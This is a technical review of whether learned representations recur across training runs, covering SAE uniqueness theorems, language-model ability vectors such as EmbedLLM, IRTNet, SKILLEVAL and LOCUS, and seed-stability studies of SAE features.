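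Nobody can check the full restricted isometry property for a realistic SAE, because with 4,096 features and 40 active at a time, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ possible sets of 80 features. Nelson and colleagues therefore require only an approximate version, which has to hold just for sets formed by combining the active features of two inputs from the data distribution. They prove that two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and codes if both satisfy this condition with δ below 1, both reconstruct every input with small enough error, and the codes are varied enough. Varied enough mainly means that each feature is the only one that some two inputs have in common, and that the activations within each active set vary in all k dimensions.

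The proof is geometric. When two features are active, every possible reconstruction lies in a plane. If both SAEs reconstruct well, each plane from the first must lie close to a plane from the second. Suppose a feature for dates is active with a legal feature on some inputs and with a sports feature on others. These two pairs give two planes that meet in a line, which is the direction of the dates feature. The matching planes in the second SAE must meet in nearly the same line, so it has nearly the same feature. If dates and law always occurred together, no intersection would separate them, and the second SAE could use a different pair of features for their plane.

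This theorem is more practical than the others because it applies to any two SAEs that meet its conditions, whether or not training found the best possible solution. But those conditions require an extremely small reconstruction error, below about 0.007 for 40 active features and activation vectors of length one, even if δ is 0. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had mean squared errors between 0.148 and 0.179, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.4, some 60 times too large. So the theorem cannot explain whatever stability those SAEs have, though it does settle whether there is a single dictionary to find in an ideal case.

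After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They found that their original assumption about varied activations was too weak. The proof needs a varied batch of inputs that share an active set in each of the two SAEs, but the original assumption covered only the first SAE. They fixed this by requiring the activations to fill a region of positive volume. Lean verified the repaired proof's explicit error bounds, but the step that derives the varied batch from the new assumption is still a conventional written proof.

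### From ideal training to real runs

Apart from the SAE result, these theorems mostly compare solutions that exactly minimise the loss on unlimited data. For a language model, such a solution may not exist. A softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so, as Marconato and colleagues point out, no model of this form can match a distribution in which some texts never occur. In a finite training set, most long passages also occur only once, followed by one particular token, and a flexible enough network can always reduce its loss a little further by making that token more probable. The loss approaches its lower limit without reaching it, so there are no exact minimisers, and a theorem about all of them is only vacuously true. Nielsen and colleagues' construction covers this case, in which the loss keeps falling and the representations need not converge.

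Real runs can also settle in different local optima, which is how Paulo and Belrose explain the differences between their SAEs. A theorem that the best solution is unique does not apply to runs that stop at other solutions.

The proofs still help with interpreting a rerun. If the descriptions from two runs differ by more than the transformations the theorem allows, at least one of its assumptions failed, and the researcher can look for which one by adding data, training for longer or measuring a condition such as approximate restricted isometry. If the descriptions match where no theorem applies, the match may come from the training setup rather than the data. The runs usually share an architecture, an optimiser and a way of choosing starting weights, and a different training procedure might fit the data equally well but produce a different description.

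## Refitting ability vectors on the same test results

Arda and colleagues refitted both IRTNet and their own method, SKILLEVAL. SKILLEVAL's ability vectors came back almost unchanged, unlike IRTNet's, although IRTNet predicts answers to new questions better. SKILLEVAL is more stable because training determines less of its result.

### Methods that learn their own coordinates

In *EmbedLLM*, Zhuang, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected the answers of 112 open language models to 36,054 questions from ten benchmarks. Their method gives each model a vector of learned numbers. A ready-made text encoder turns each question into 768 numbers, and a learned projection shrinks these to the length of the model vectors. The method then multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and passes the products to a linear classifier, which predicts whether the model answers correctly. Training adjusts the model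 vectors, the projection and the classifier together.

The vectors have three main uses. The first is predicting whether a model will answer a new question correctly. EmbedLLM did this with 74.1% accuracy, compared with 71.5% for a method that looks up similar questions. The second is routing, which means sending each question to the model with the highest predicted chance of success. The third is predicting a model's score on a benchmark left out of the training data. For seven of the ten benchmarks, the predicted and actual rankings of held-out models agreed significantly in at least 93 of 100 random splits. For the other three, they agreed significantly in 3 to 10 splits, close to the 5 expected by chance.

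*Learning Compact Representations of LLM Abilities via Item Response Theory* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds IRTNet on the same data. It replaces the classifier with the item response model, where the chance of success depends on a·θ − b and θ is the language model's ability vector. A set of small networks processes the question's text encoding, and two linear layers turn the result into the item vector a and the difficulty b. With 232 numbers per language model, IRTNet routed 67.4% of test questions to a model that answered correctly, compared with 60.2% for EmbedLLM. *IRT-Router* (2025) also uses item response models for routing.

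Both teams argue that their vectors are meaningful. Zhuang and colleagues found that models that share a trait, such as specialising in coding or physics, lie closer to each other than to other models. Chen and colleagues found the same for families such as Llama and Qwen. They also averaged b over each benchmark's questions, and the averages correlated at −0.97 with the benchmarks' actual accuracies. But all of this evidence can come from a single training run. It shows that one set of vectors contains information about model families, but it doesn't show whether another run would put the models in the same places.

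Zhuang and colleagues also expected two models with identical answers to get identical vectors, and thought their method easily met this condition. Patel, Cocke and Joshi (2026) tested this in *LOCUS*. They trained EmbedLLM, froze everything except the model vectors, and learned the vectors again from the same answers, as if a clone of each model had joined the pool. The clones' vectors were far from the originals, and predictions from the two sets of vectors disagreed in up to 8.1% of cases.

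Rotation cannot explain this result. With the question side frozen, rotating a model's vector changes its predictions, so the clone's vector has to use the original coordinate system. In EmbedLLM's original form, finding one model's vector is then an ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best solution if the question vectors vary in every dimension and do not perfectly separate right from wrong answers. The likely causes of the movement are training that stops before reaching that solution and the hidden layers that Patel and colleagues added in some versions. The vector moved far while its predictions got only modestly worse, which suggests that the answers constrain it only weakly.

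Training IRTNet from scratch leaves the ability vectors even less constrained. The layer that produces *a* is linear, so it can compensate for any invertible linear map of those vectors. Two runs could therefore make identical predictions but differ in which language models they place close together. The clusters that Chen and colleagues found may well recur, but the equations do not guarantee it.

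### A method that names its skills in advance

Arda and colleagues remove most of this freedom by deciding what each coordinate stands for before training starts. They use the results of 3,811 language models on 9,523 questions, about 36 million answers in all, each marked right or wrong. The questions come from five benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), BBH (a varied set of reasoning puzzles), GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (reasoning about long stories) and IFEval (following instructions about format).

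To get a list of skills, they asked the language model GPT-4o-mini to name two to four skills that each question requires. This gave 13,276 different phrases. A text encoder turned each phrase into a vector, and a clustering procedure merged similar phrases into 100 groups, such as "quadratic formula" and "word count constraints". The result is a table called a Q-matrix, with a row for each question and a column for each skill. A cell is 1 if the question needs the skill and 0 otherwise. The average question has 1.5 skills and the average skill has about 139 questions, but 36% of the skills have fewer than ten.

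The fitted model is

P(correct) = sigmoid(f(α(θ − d) ⊙ q))

Here θ holds one number between 0 and 1 for each of a language model's skills, d holds the question's difficulty on each skill, and α sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and q is the question's row in the Q-matrix, so multiplying by q removes every skill marked 0. The function f is a small network with non-negative weights, so a higher ability never lowers the predicted chance of success. SKILLEVAL computes α and d from the question's text, so it can handle new questions.

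The zeros in the Q-matrix stop the coordinates from rotating. Suppose one question needs only the first skill and another needs only the second. The prediction for the first question then depends only on the first ability. A rotation would make it depend on both abilities, which the zero for the second skill rules out. The non-negative weights rule out sign flips. *Beyond Scores* (2026) similarly fits a related network to a list of abilities that it fixes in advance.

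### Results of the refits

Arda and colleagues trained SKILLEVAL with five seeds and compared it with repeated training runs of IRTNet at three sizes. The correlations below are computed for each dimension, then averaged over dimensions and pairs of runs. AUC is the chance, as a percentage, that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 50.

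| Method | Raw correlation between runs | After the best rotation | AUC on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRTNet, 232 dimensions | 0.00 | 0.43 | 75.0 |
| IRTNet, 512 dimensions | 0.00 | 0.17 | 75.1 |
| IRTNet, 1,024 dimensions | 0.00 | 0.10 | 75.4 |
| SKILLEVAL, 100 skills | 0.96 | 0.96 | 72.2 |

SKILLEVAL, which has the stable coordinates, scored about three points lower in AUC than IRTNet on unseen questions. Arda and colleagues attribute the gap to the Q-matrix, which restricts each question in SKILLEVAL to its assigned skills, while IRTNet lets every question draw on all its dimensions. IRTNet also has at least 34 times as many trainable parameters. On questions that both methods had seen in training, with only some models' answers held back, both had an AUC of about 81 to 82.

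SKILLEVAL does better at comparing language models. Its predicted scores correlated with the models' actual scores at 0.977 on MATH and 0.966 on IFEval, against 0.852 and 0.718 for IRTNet. Both systems were also trained three times as routers, which choose a model to answer each question. The models SKILLEVAL chose answered correctly 65.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% for IRTNet and 61.6% for always using the strongest single model. In another test, the router picked the cheapest model whose predicted chance of success passed a threshold, and it nearly matched the strongest model's accuracy at a quarter of the computing cost.

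IRTNet's runs could have chosen different models and still had steady routing accuracy, since many of the 3,811 candidates may be able to answer a given question. A more informative test would compare two runs' predicted probabilities cell by cell. If those matched, the differences between the vectors would be harmless by definition, however low the correlations were. Arda and colleagues report only average accuracy and AUC, and two runs can match on both while disagreeing about many cells.

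### The chance level of an alignment

To interpret the correlations after rotation, we need a baseline for how high they would be if the vectors were unrelated. Arda and colleagues give none, but we can derive a rough one. Let X and Y be two unrelated tables with M rows (language models) and d columns, and draw every cell independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The best rotation of Y maximizes the sum of the products of matching cells in X and the rotated Y. By a standard result, this maximum is the sum of the singular values of the d × d matrix XᵀY, which measure how much the matrix stretches space in each of d directions.

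1. Each cell of XᵀY adds up M products of unrelated numbers, so its typical size is √M.
2. For a d × d matrix of independent bell-curve numbers with variance 1, the singular values average (8/3π)√d, or about 0.85√d.
3. The d singular values of XᵀY therefore add up to about 0.85 · d · √d · √M.
4. Dividing by Md, the total squared size of either table, turns this sum into a correlation:

chance level ≈ 0.85 √(d/M)

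With M = 3,811 and d = 232, the chance level is 0.21. The formula assumes that d is much smaller than M. With a small correction for larger d, it gives 0.31 for 512 dimensions and 0.43 for 1,024.

About half of the 0.43 that IRTNet reached at 232 dimensions could come from the alignment itself. The rest may reflect shared structure, but scores varied widely between pairs of runs, with a standard deviation of 0.22. A score one standard deviation below the mean would be 0.21, about what alignment alone could produce. The two larger versions scored 0.17 and 0.10, well below their baselines, which is unexpected because unrelated tables should give the lowest scores.

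Unequal variances could explain this. The derivation assumes that the vectors vary equally in all d directions. If nearly all the variance lies in k directions, and every coordinate mixes those directions, then k replaces d in the formula. A correlation of 0.17 would be the chance level for about 150 equally strong directions, and 0.10 for about 50. The same reasoning would lower the baseline for the 232-dimensional version and make its 0.43 more impressive. Arda and colleagues got the same three values when they centred and rescaled the tables before aligning them, which rules out the possibility that the rotation used up some of its freedom matching column averages.

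The baseline therefore depends on the actual vectors. It can be estimated, for example, by shuffling the rows of one run's table, so that each language model receives another model's vector, and then aligning the tables again. Shuffling keeps the variances and correlations of the columns but destroys any real correspondence between the runs. Without such a baseline, the results for 512 and 1,024 dimensions give no evidence of shared structure. They also do not show that larger versions are less stable, because the baseline may change with size too.

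A rotation also cannot undo every change that leaves IRTNet's predictions the same, since any invertible linear map does so. This alone probably does not explain a correlation of 0.10. Suppose the first run's coordinates are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the second run's are the first's multiplied by a matrix of normally distributed random entries. The same average of singular values shows that the best rotation would still give a correlation of about 0.85. Only a map that stretched a few directions far more than the others would lower the correlation to near 0.10.

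A better test would fit a general linear map from one run to the other on half of the language models, then measure the correlation on the other half. Unrelated tables would score about zero at any size, because chance matches in the first half would not carry over to the second. The test would also no longer count harmless linear differences between runs as instability.

### What SKILLEVAL's stability shows

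SKILLEVAL needs no alignment, so the chance level is zero and its 0.96 reflects real agreement between runs. But the five runs shared the same Q-matrix, which fixed most of what could have varied. Once the Q-matrix exists, the fit doesn't use the skill names, so swapping the labels "quadratic formula" and "word count constraints" would change neither the scores nor their stability. A Q-matrix filled in at random might also give stable scores, since it too would tie each coordinate to a fixed set of questions. Fitting one would show how much of the 0.96 depends on the skills making sense.

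Overall strength could also account for part of the figure, because a strong model tends to score high on most skills. Arda and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single factor explained 79% of the variance across six benchmarks. Scores on each skill could therefore correlate well between runs even if the estimates of each model's particular strengths and weaknesses differed. Subtracting each model's average over all skills before computing the correlation would test for this.

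Skill extraction, which came before training, had the most room for variation. Arda and colleagues extracted skills twice more for the 2,470 MATH and GPQA questions that have a reference solution, using the same prompt and model. The two sets of labels had an overlap of 0.73 (shared words divided by all words in either set). When GPT-4o-mini also saw the solution, the overlap with the labels from the question alone fell to 0.37. Another language model, asked whether the labels made with or without the solution were better, showed no overall preference. So the same questions seem to have several acceptable lists of skills.

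It is unclear how much this affects the final scores. Two differently worded labels may end up in the same cluster, which would make the Q-matrix more stable than the labels it is built from, but a few changed phrases could also move the boundaries between clusters. Arda and colleagues did not rerun the whole pipeline, and they acknowledge that they never separately varied the prompt, the clustering algorithm or the text encoder. They did vary the number of skills from 50 to 500, and AUC stayed between 71.6 and 72.1. This suggests that the predictions depend little on the number of skills, but it also means that the test results give little reason to prefer one division into skills over another.

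Changing the data while keeping the network and Q-matrix frozen shifted the scores much more than changing the seed did. Arda and colleagues estimated the profiles of 200 new language models from small samples of answers and compared them with profiles based on all 7,618 answers. The average per-skill correlation was 0.57 with 500 random answers and 0.66 when an adaptive procedure chose each question based on earlier answers. Rare skills are an obvious cause of the low correlations, since a random sample of 500 will often contain no question for a skill that has fewer than ten. A profile can still predict benchmark scores well when its individual skill scores would change with more data. The same 500 random answers predicted benchmark scores with an average error of 4.9 percentage points, close to the 4.2 from all the answers.

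Further analysis of the scores can add instability. Arda and colleagues drew a graph linking one skill to another if most models that master the second also master the first, but not the reverse. They counted a skill as mastered if a model's average predicted chance of success on its questions was above 0.5. This gave 304 direct links. The graph had 391 direct links at a cut-off of 0.4 and 209 at 0.6, and only 29 appeared in all three versions. These counts overstate the instability, because a link that disappears may survive as a longer path. Still, stable scores alone are not enough to support a claim about a particular pair of skills.

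### Whether the scores measure the named skills

On held-out questions, the correlation between a language model's scores and its accuracy on each skill averaged 0.73 across models. This figure rises if some skills are easier for every model, so Arda and colleagues ran a stricter check across models, one skill at a time. They computed partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities are related after removing what a third can explain. If the scores reflect the named skills, they should predict accuracy on those skills even among models that are equally good overall.

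| Accuracy removed first | Partial correlation | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on each of the 5 benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 | none given |

The placebo used the scores from one training run but shuffled which held-out questions belonged to which skill, only within each benchmark. It reached 0.22 in the first row because a score for a mathematical skill also predicts accuracy on randomly chosen mathematics questions. More than half of the 0.35 could therefore reflect differences between benchmarks rather than between skills. Removing benchmark accuracy brought the placebo to about zero and left 0.135 for the real scores, which is modest evidence that they contain finer information than benchmark accuracy.

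Very little was left after removing accuracy on the subtasks, the sections into which the benchmarks' designers divided their questions. This may be partly because GPT-4o-mini saw the subtask's name when it listed the skills for the Q-matrix. The result means that the 38 subtask averages contain nearly all the information this test could detect in the 100 scores. Those averages would also be perfectly stable, since computing them involves no random seed. The skills could still be real, because if a subtask tests one skill, removing subtask accuracy also removes that skill.

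Three annotators with engineering degrees checked 780 pairs of a question and its labeled skill, and the majority agreed that the question needed the skill in 83.6% of them. The annotators did not look for skills missing from the Q-matrix. Their agreement also does not show that a model's number for a skill, learned from one set of questions, applies to other questions with the same label.

Withholding benchmarks from training tests that last point more directly. When Arda and colleagues trained SKILLEVAL without MuSR and IFEval, its routing was 47.0% accurate on MuSR, about the same as always using the strongest model (46.7%). On IFEval its accuracy was 41.0%, worse than choosing a model at random (43.7%) and far below always using the strongest model (73.1%). Only 23% of IFEval's questions involved skills with no training questions, so those skills explain only part of the failure. Most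 of the other questions relied entirely on skills SKILLEVAL had learned from other benchmarks, and the scores for those skills evidently did not carry over well.

### One ability per language model

When each language model has a single ability, two fits cannot differ by a rotation, because there is only one axis. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) give each model an ability θ and use the score aθ + b for each question, where a cannot be negative and b is the question's easiness. They prove that the predictions then determine the order of the abilities. On any question where a is positive, the more able of two models always has the higher predicted chance of success. Two fits that give the same predictions must therefore rank the models in the same order, even if they use different units or a different zero point.

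Qu and colleagues state that the same holds for the order of the easiness values, but this needs an extra convention. For example, suppose one question has a = 1 and b = 0, and another has a = 3 and b = −1, so the first has the higher easiness. Subtracting 1 from every ability and adding each question's a to its b leaves the predictions unchanged, but the easiness values become 1 and 2, which reverses their order. The usual remedy is to fix the average ability at zero. Another is to define difficulty as the ability at which a model has an even chance of success. In the example, this difficulty is 0 for the first question and 1/3 for the second before the shift, and −1 and −2/3 after it, so the order stays the same.

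A model can predict well with only one ability per language model. In the experiment by Arda and colleagues, such a model, which also learned a separate a and b for every question, reached an AUC of 86.2 on questions it had seen in training. SKILLEVAL and IRTNet, which use many abilities, both stayed below 82. The single-ability model cannot handle new questions, because it has no way to work out their a and b, but it can fill gaps in an existing table.

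Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, fitted a model of this kind to the answers that 1,000 open language models gave to the 14,042 questions in MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. They also split the language models at random into two groups of 500 and fitted each group separately. The two sets of question difficulties correlated at 0.992. This is a harder test than changing the seed, because the two fits shared no answers. But it is easier than it sounds, because the 1,000 models represent 50 combinations of base family and size, so each group contained models closely related to those in the other.

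The difficulties recur almost perfectly, but they are much harder to explain. Nine measures of a question's structure and wording, such as sentence depth and the rarity of its words, accounted for 3.6% of the variation in difficulty. A text encoder that processed the whole question with its answer options accounted for only about 13%. One of the nine measures, the concreteness of the vocabulary, was related to difficulty in opposite directions in science and mathematics subjects and in other subjects. That difference was no longer statistically significant once Paquin and Jain accounted for the similarity between questions on the same subject. An explanation of difficulty can therefore depend on which subjects an analyst includes and how the analyst calculates the error.

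Paquin and Jain object to extracting dimensions from the answers and interpreting them afterwards, because the dimensions are never tested against data that could reject them. They instead defined two abilities before fitting their model, one for science and mathematics and one for everything else, which amounts to a Q-matrix with two columns. This model predicted held-out answers better than a model with a single ability, though the two abilities correlated at 0.965. The division is therefore probably real, but language models still differ mostly in overall strength.

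### Vectors computed without refitting

Some methods avoid the problem by calculating each model's description directly instead of learning it. In a log-likelihood map, a language model's coordinates are the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to a fixed list of texts. Each coordinate has a fixed meaning, and repeating the calculation gives the same result apart from numerical noise. However, the coordinates depend on which texts are chosen, and the method requires access to the models' probabilities.

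Patel and colleagues describe another approach, LLM-DNA, which encodes a model's questions and answers as a vector and uses a random matrix to reduce the number of dimensions. A different matrix would change the coordinates but nearly preserve the distances between models if it kept enough dimensions. All the models must answer the same questions, and the vectors do not by themselves predict success on new questions.

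Patel and colleagues' own method, LOCUS, uses an encoder trained once on the results of many language models. The encoder takes a set of questions and a model's scores on them, and computes a vector of 128 numbers in a single pass. The order of the questions doesn't affect the vector. Two models with identical results on the same questions therefore always get identical vectors, a condition that EmbedLLM failed. With 1,024 training questions, LOCUS still routed 64.7% of test questions correctly, against 63.4% for IRTNet and 59.6% for EmbedLLM, and it was about as good as IRTNet at predicting individual answers.

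The vectors also stayed stable when Patel and colleagues changed the questions. For one model, CodeLlama-13b, the new vectors were closer to its original vector than other models' vectors were. Across all pairs of models, the distance between two vectors correlated at 0.89 with how often the models differed in which questions they got right. But these tests all used one trained encoder. LOCUS describes a model without randomness, but the encoder's training began from random weights, so a second encoder might arrange the same models differently. Only retraining the encoder would show whether it does.

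One further experiment suggests that a LOCUS vector, much like SKILLEVAL's 100 scores, is largely a summary of a model's accuracy by task. For each language model, Patel and colleagues generated a random set of right and wrong answers that matched only the model's accuracy on each benchmark. They put these answers through the encoder and looked for the nearest real vectors. With 8,192 questions, the original model was among the ten nearest of 112 almost 97% of the time, compared with about 9% by chance. The particular questions a model gets right therefore seem to add little to its position.

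## Retraining sparse autoencoders on the same network

An SAE has no Q-matrix to specify in advance what its features should stand for, so the sparsity rule, the data and the random starting weights determine which directions it learns. To find out how much depends on the starting weights, researchers change them, retrain the SAE on the same network and count the features that reappear.

### Two runs and nine runs

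Paulo and Belrose published the first version of their results in January 2025. Their main SAEs used the TopK rule, had 32,768 features, and were trained on one layer of Pythia-160M over the first 8 billion tokens of Pythia's training text. When they changed only the random seed, 42% of features recurred under their strict matching rule. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3.1 8B, a model 50 times larger, 30% of features recurred.

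The Llama figure is more striking but harder to interpret, because the model, the dictionary size and the training text all changed at once. Paulo and Belrose changed one setting at a time on Pythia. The overlap fell as the dictionary grew and as more features could be active at once, and it rose with training time. It was lower in the early layers and the last layer than in the middle of the network. They conclude that SAEs seem to diverge as they get larger.

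They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, making nine in all. About 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This result is more informative than the 42% because it shows that features differ greatly in how often they recur, from some that appear in almost every run to a large group that almost never reappears. If every feature had the same 42% chance of recurring in another run, the chance of missing all eight would be 0.58⁸, or about 1.3%. The real share is nearly 30 times as large. The curve that Paulo and Belrose fitted to these counts levels off above zero, which implies that some features would never have a counterpart, though nine runs are weak evidence for that.

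### A recurrence rate for each feature

Estimating how often one particular feature recurs takes many more runs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each on 1 billion tokens, and again only the starting weights differed. They took one run as the anchor. For each of its 16,384 features, they searched the other 95 dictionaries for a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. The estimated reappearance probability is

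p̂ = (number of other runs with a match) / 95

With 95 comparisons, the standard error of this estimate is at most about 0.05. With only eight, it could be as high as 0.18.

The average p̂ was about 0.75, so a feature picked at random had about a three in four chance of turning up in another run. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if p̂ is at least 0.95 (a match in at least 91 of the 95 runs) and unstable if p̂ is at most 0.05 (a match in no more than four). By these definitions, 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable.

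The remaining 38% of features lie between the two cut-offs, which is somewhat more than their description of two groups with relatively few in between suggests. For the overall average to be 0.75, these features must recur roughly 60% of the time. A researcher who picks a feature from a single run therefore has a fair chance of picking one that is neither dependable nor a fluke.

### An average instead of a count

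Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, report more favourable results. They use the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC, which is the average similarity of two runs' features after one-to-one matching:

PW-MCC = (1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, a′ₘ₍ᵢ₎)|

Here n is the number of features, aᵢ is the direction of feature i in the first run, and m(i) is that feature's partner in the second run. With more than two runs, the reported score is the mean over all pairs of runs. The two three-feature dictionaries compared earlier would score 0.93.

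Song and colleagues trained seven SAE designs on Pythia-160M, each with 16,384 features, 500 million tokens and three seeds. TopK had the highest consistency score, 0.82. It also came first on the larger model Gemma-2-2B, scoring 0.79 with 65,536 features. Chance contributes little to these scores, because the best matches between random directions in dictionaries of the Pythia size would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15. Song and colleagues conclude that a suitable design and training can produce high consistency.

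The score of 0.82 is an average similarity, not the share of features that recurred. A pair with a cosine of 0.6 adds 0.6 to the total being averaged, but it would not be counted at all under a threshold of 0.7. Paulo and Belrose's runs would therefore score higher on an average than on a count. Their average similarity was 0.72 for the pairs on which their two matchings agreed, which made up at least 42% of the total, and 0.33 for the rest. The overall average was thus at least 0.49, which is still well below 0.82.

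Some of the rest comes from how Song and colleagues chose their settings. For each design, they tried several levels of sparsity and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. For TopK on Pythia, they tried values of k from 20 to 640, and 20 scored highest. This is a reasonable way to find out what is achievable, but it makes 0.82 a best case rather than a typical result. A k of 20 was also the sparsest setting they tried, which fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that overlap falls as more features can be active.

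A single average also hides large differences between common and rare features. In the TopK SAEs, matched features that fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had a mean cosine of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for those that fired more than 26,700 times per million. Song and colleagues reproduced this pattern in synthetic data, where frequent groups of concepts took up more than their share of the dictionary and left too little room for rare ones. However, frequency does not fully explain which features recur. Paulo and Belrose also found that the most frequent features recurred in all eight other runs and the rarest in none, but many unmatched features fired more often than features that always recurred.

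Song and colleagues also checked whether cosine similarity tracks what features seem to respond to. A language model described each feature, then rated how alike the descriptions of matched features were from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58, and 1.7 for pairs below about 0.11. One exception was a pair in the second-highest band of similarity, from 0.34 to 0.58, in which both features responded to the word "yellow". A threshold of 0.7 would have counted both as failing to recur.

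### Why the headline figures differ

| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M |
| Features | 32,768 | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 1 billion | 500 million |
| Measure | Encoder and decoder agree, both cosines at least 0.7 | Nearest decoder direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 | Average decoder cosine |
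| Result for TopK | 42% | 75% | 0.82 |

The matching rule must account for some of the gap between 42% and 75%. Any feature that passes Paulo and Belrose's test also passes the looser one, so the strict count can only be lower. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports both counts for the same SAEs, which would be good practice for other papers too. It also excludes features whose encoder and decoder directions barely agree, since most of these collapsed during training. The percentage can also depend on which features a researcher includes in the total.

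Gerasimov and colleagues took the 0.7 threshold from Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), who used it for a different purpose in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Leask and colleagues added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. On GPT-2, features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error, while closer ones tended to increase it because they duplicated existing features. For Gemma 2, they set the threshold at 0.4, so the same cut-off may be too strict for one network and about right for another. When Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold on GPT-2, the percentages changed but the ranking of SAE designs did not.

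Differences in network and dictionary size cannot explain the whole gap. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 features on a version of Pythia-160M, and between 53% and 57% of features were stable at each of three layers. Stable features recur at least 95% of the time, so the average recurrence rate across all features was at least 50%, even if the other features never recurred. Training length cannot explain the gap either, because longer training increases overlap, and Paulo and Belrose trained for eight times as long. The encoder requirement is a likely cause, as are the choice of layer output, the training text and the sparsity level.

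The share of unstable features can vary widely by layer. With 16,384 features on GPT-2, it fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10. It was 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B, so a larger network does not always give a less stable SAE. Small differences between these figures mean little, since at layer 7 of GPT-2, 8% of features were unstable and 45% were stable in this set of experiments, compared with 10% and 52% in the main experiment.

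Dictionary size has less consistent effects than Paulo and Belrose's results suggest. At layer 4 of GPT-2, quadrupling the dictionary to 65,536 features cut the unstable share from 22% to 9%. At layer 7 of Pythia, the same change raised it from 6% to 47%. On Gemma, the stable share fell at all three layers, but most of the lost share went to the middle group rather than the unstable one.

Song and colleagues' synthetic data suggest how size could have opposite effects. They generated activations from a known set of true features and trained TopK SAEs of different sizes:

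| True features | Dictionary size | Average cosine with the truth | Average cosine between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the first case, the dictionary had more places than there were true features, so several learned features could resemble the same true one, and different runs filled the extra places differently. Part of the gap between 0.95 and 0.77 arises because the first figure covers only the best match for each of the 80 true features, while the second covers all 160 learned ones. In the second case, the dictionary was too small for any run to represent every true feature. Enlarging a dictionary could help in the second case but hurt in the first. Nobody knows how many true features a layer of a real network has, or whether that number is well defined, so it is hard to tell in advance which case applies.

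### Architecture and reconstruction quality

Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activation vectors that the SAE reproduces. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity.

| Design | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
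|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

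The plain ReLU design had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed the activations less well than TopK with about the same number of active features. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction.

The table also shows that stability depends on more than reconstruction quality. The second ReLU row and the first TopK row have nearly the same explained variance, yet TopK has about nine times as many unstable features. JumpReLU with 93 active features and TopK with 80 have equal explained variance, but the share of unstable features is a third as large in JumpReLU. In both comparisons, the more stable SAE used more active features, so the added stability came with lower sparsity. Paulo and Belrose, who also found ReLU more stable than TopK, suggest that TopK's abrupt switching of features on and off creates more local optima where training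 can get stuck.

Earlier studies of ReLU SAEs reported greater stability. Paulo and Belrose cite Leask and colleagues and Braun, Taylor and colleagues (*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, 2024) as finding that SAEs trained on GPT-2 with different seeds shared more than 90% of their features. They attribute the difference to the earlier SAEs' design and smaller size. Design is the better explanation, at least for Braun and colleagues, because the SAE they compared across seeds was not much smaller in practice. About 26,000 of its initial 46,080 dictionary entries remained in use, compared with the 32,768 entries in Paulo and Belrose's main SAEs.

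An L1 penalty does not guarantee stability, however. Braun and colleagues also trained "end-to-end" SAEs with the same ReLU design and penalty. These SAEs only had to keep the language model's output probabilities close to the original when their output replaced the activation vector, even if it did not reconstruct that vector accurately. Their features differed greatly between seeds, presumably because many sets of features can lead to the same output. When Braun and colleagues also required the activations in later layers to stay close to the originals, the features were again similar across seeds.

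Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking. On Pythia, TopK scored 0.82, BatchTopK 0.77, Gated (another design with an L1 penalty) 0.74, JumpReLU 0.49 and plain ReLU 0.47. They had expected TopK to do well because of a theorem about exactly sparse codes. But the theorem requires about 10¹³³ training examples for their best TopK SAE, so it cannot explain the result. They treat high scores on real data as evidence of approximate consistency, not a guarantee.

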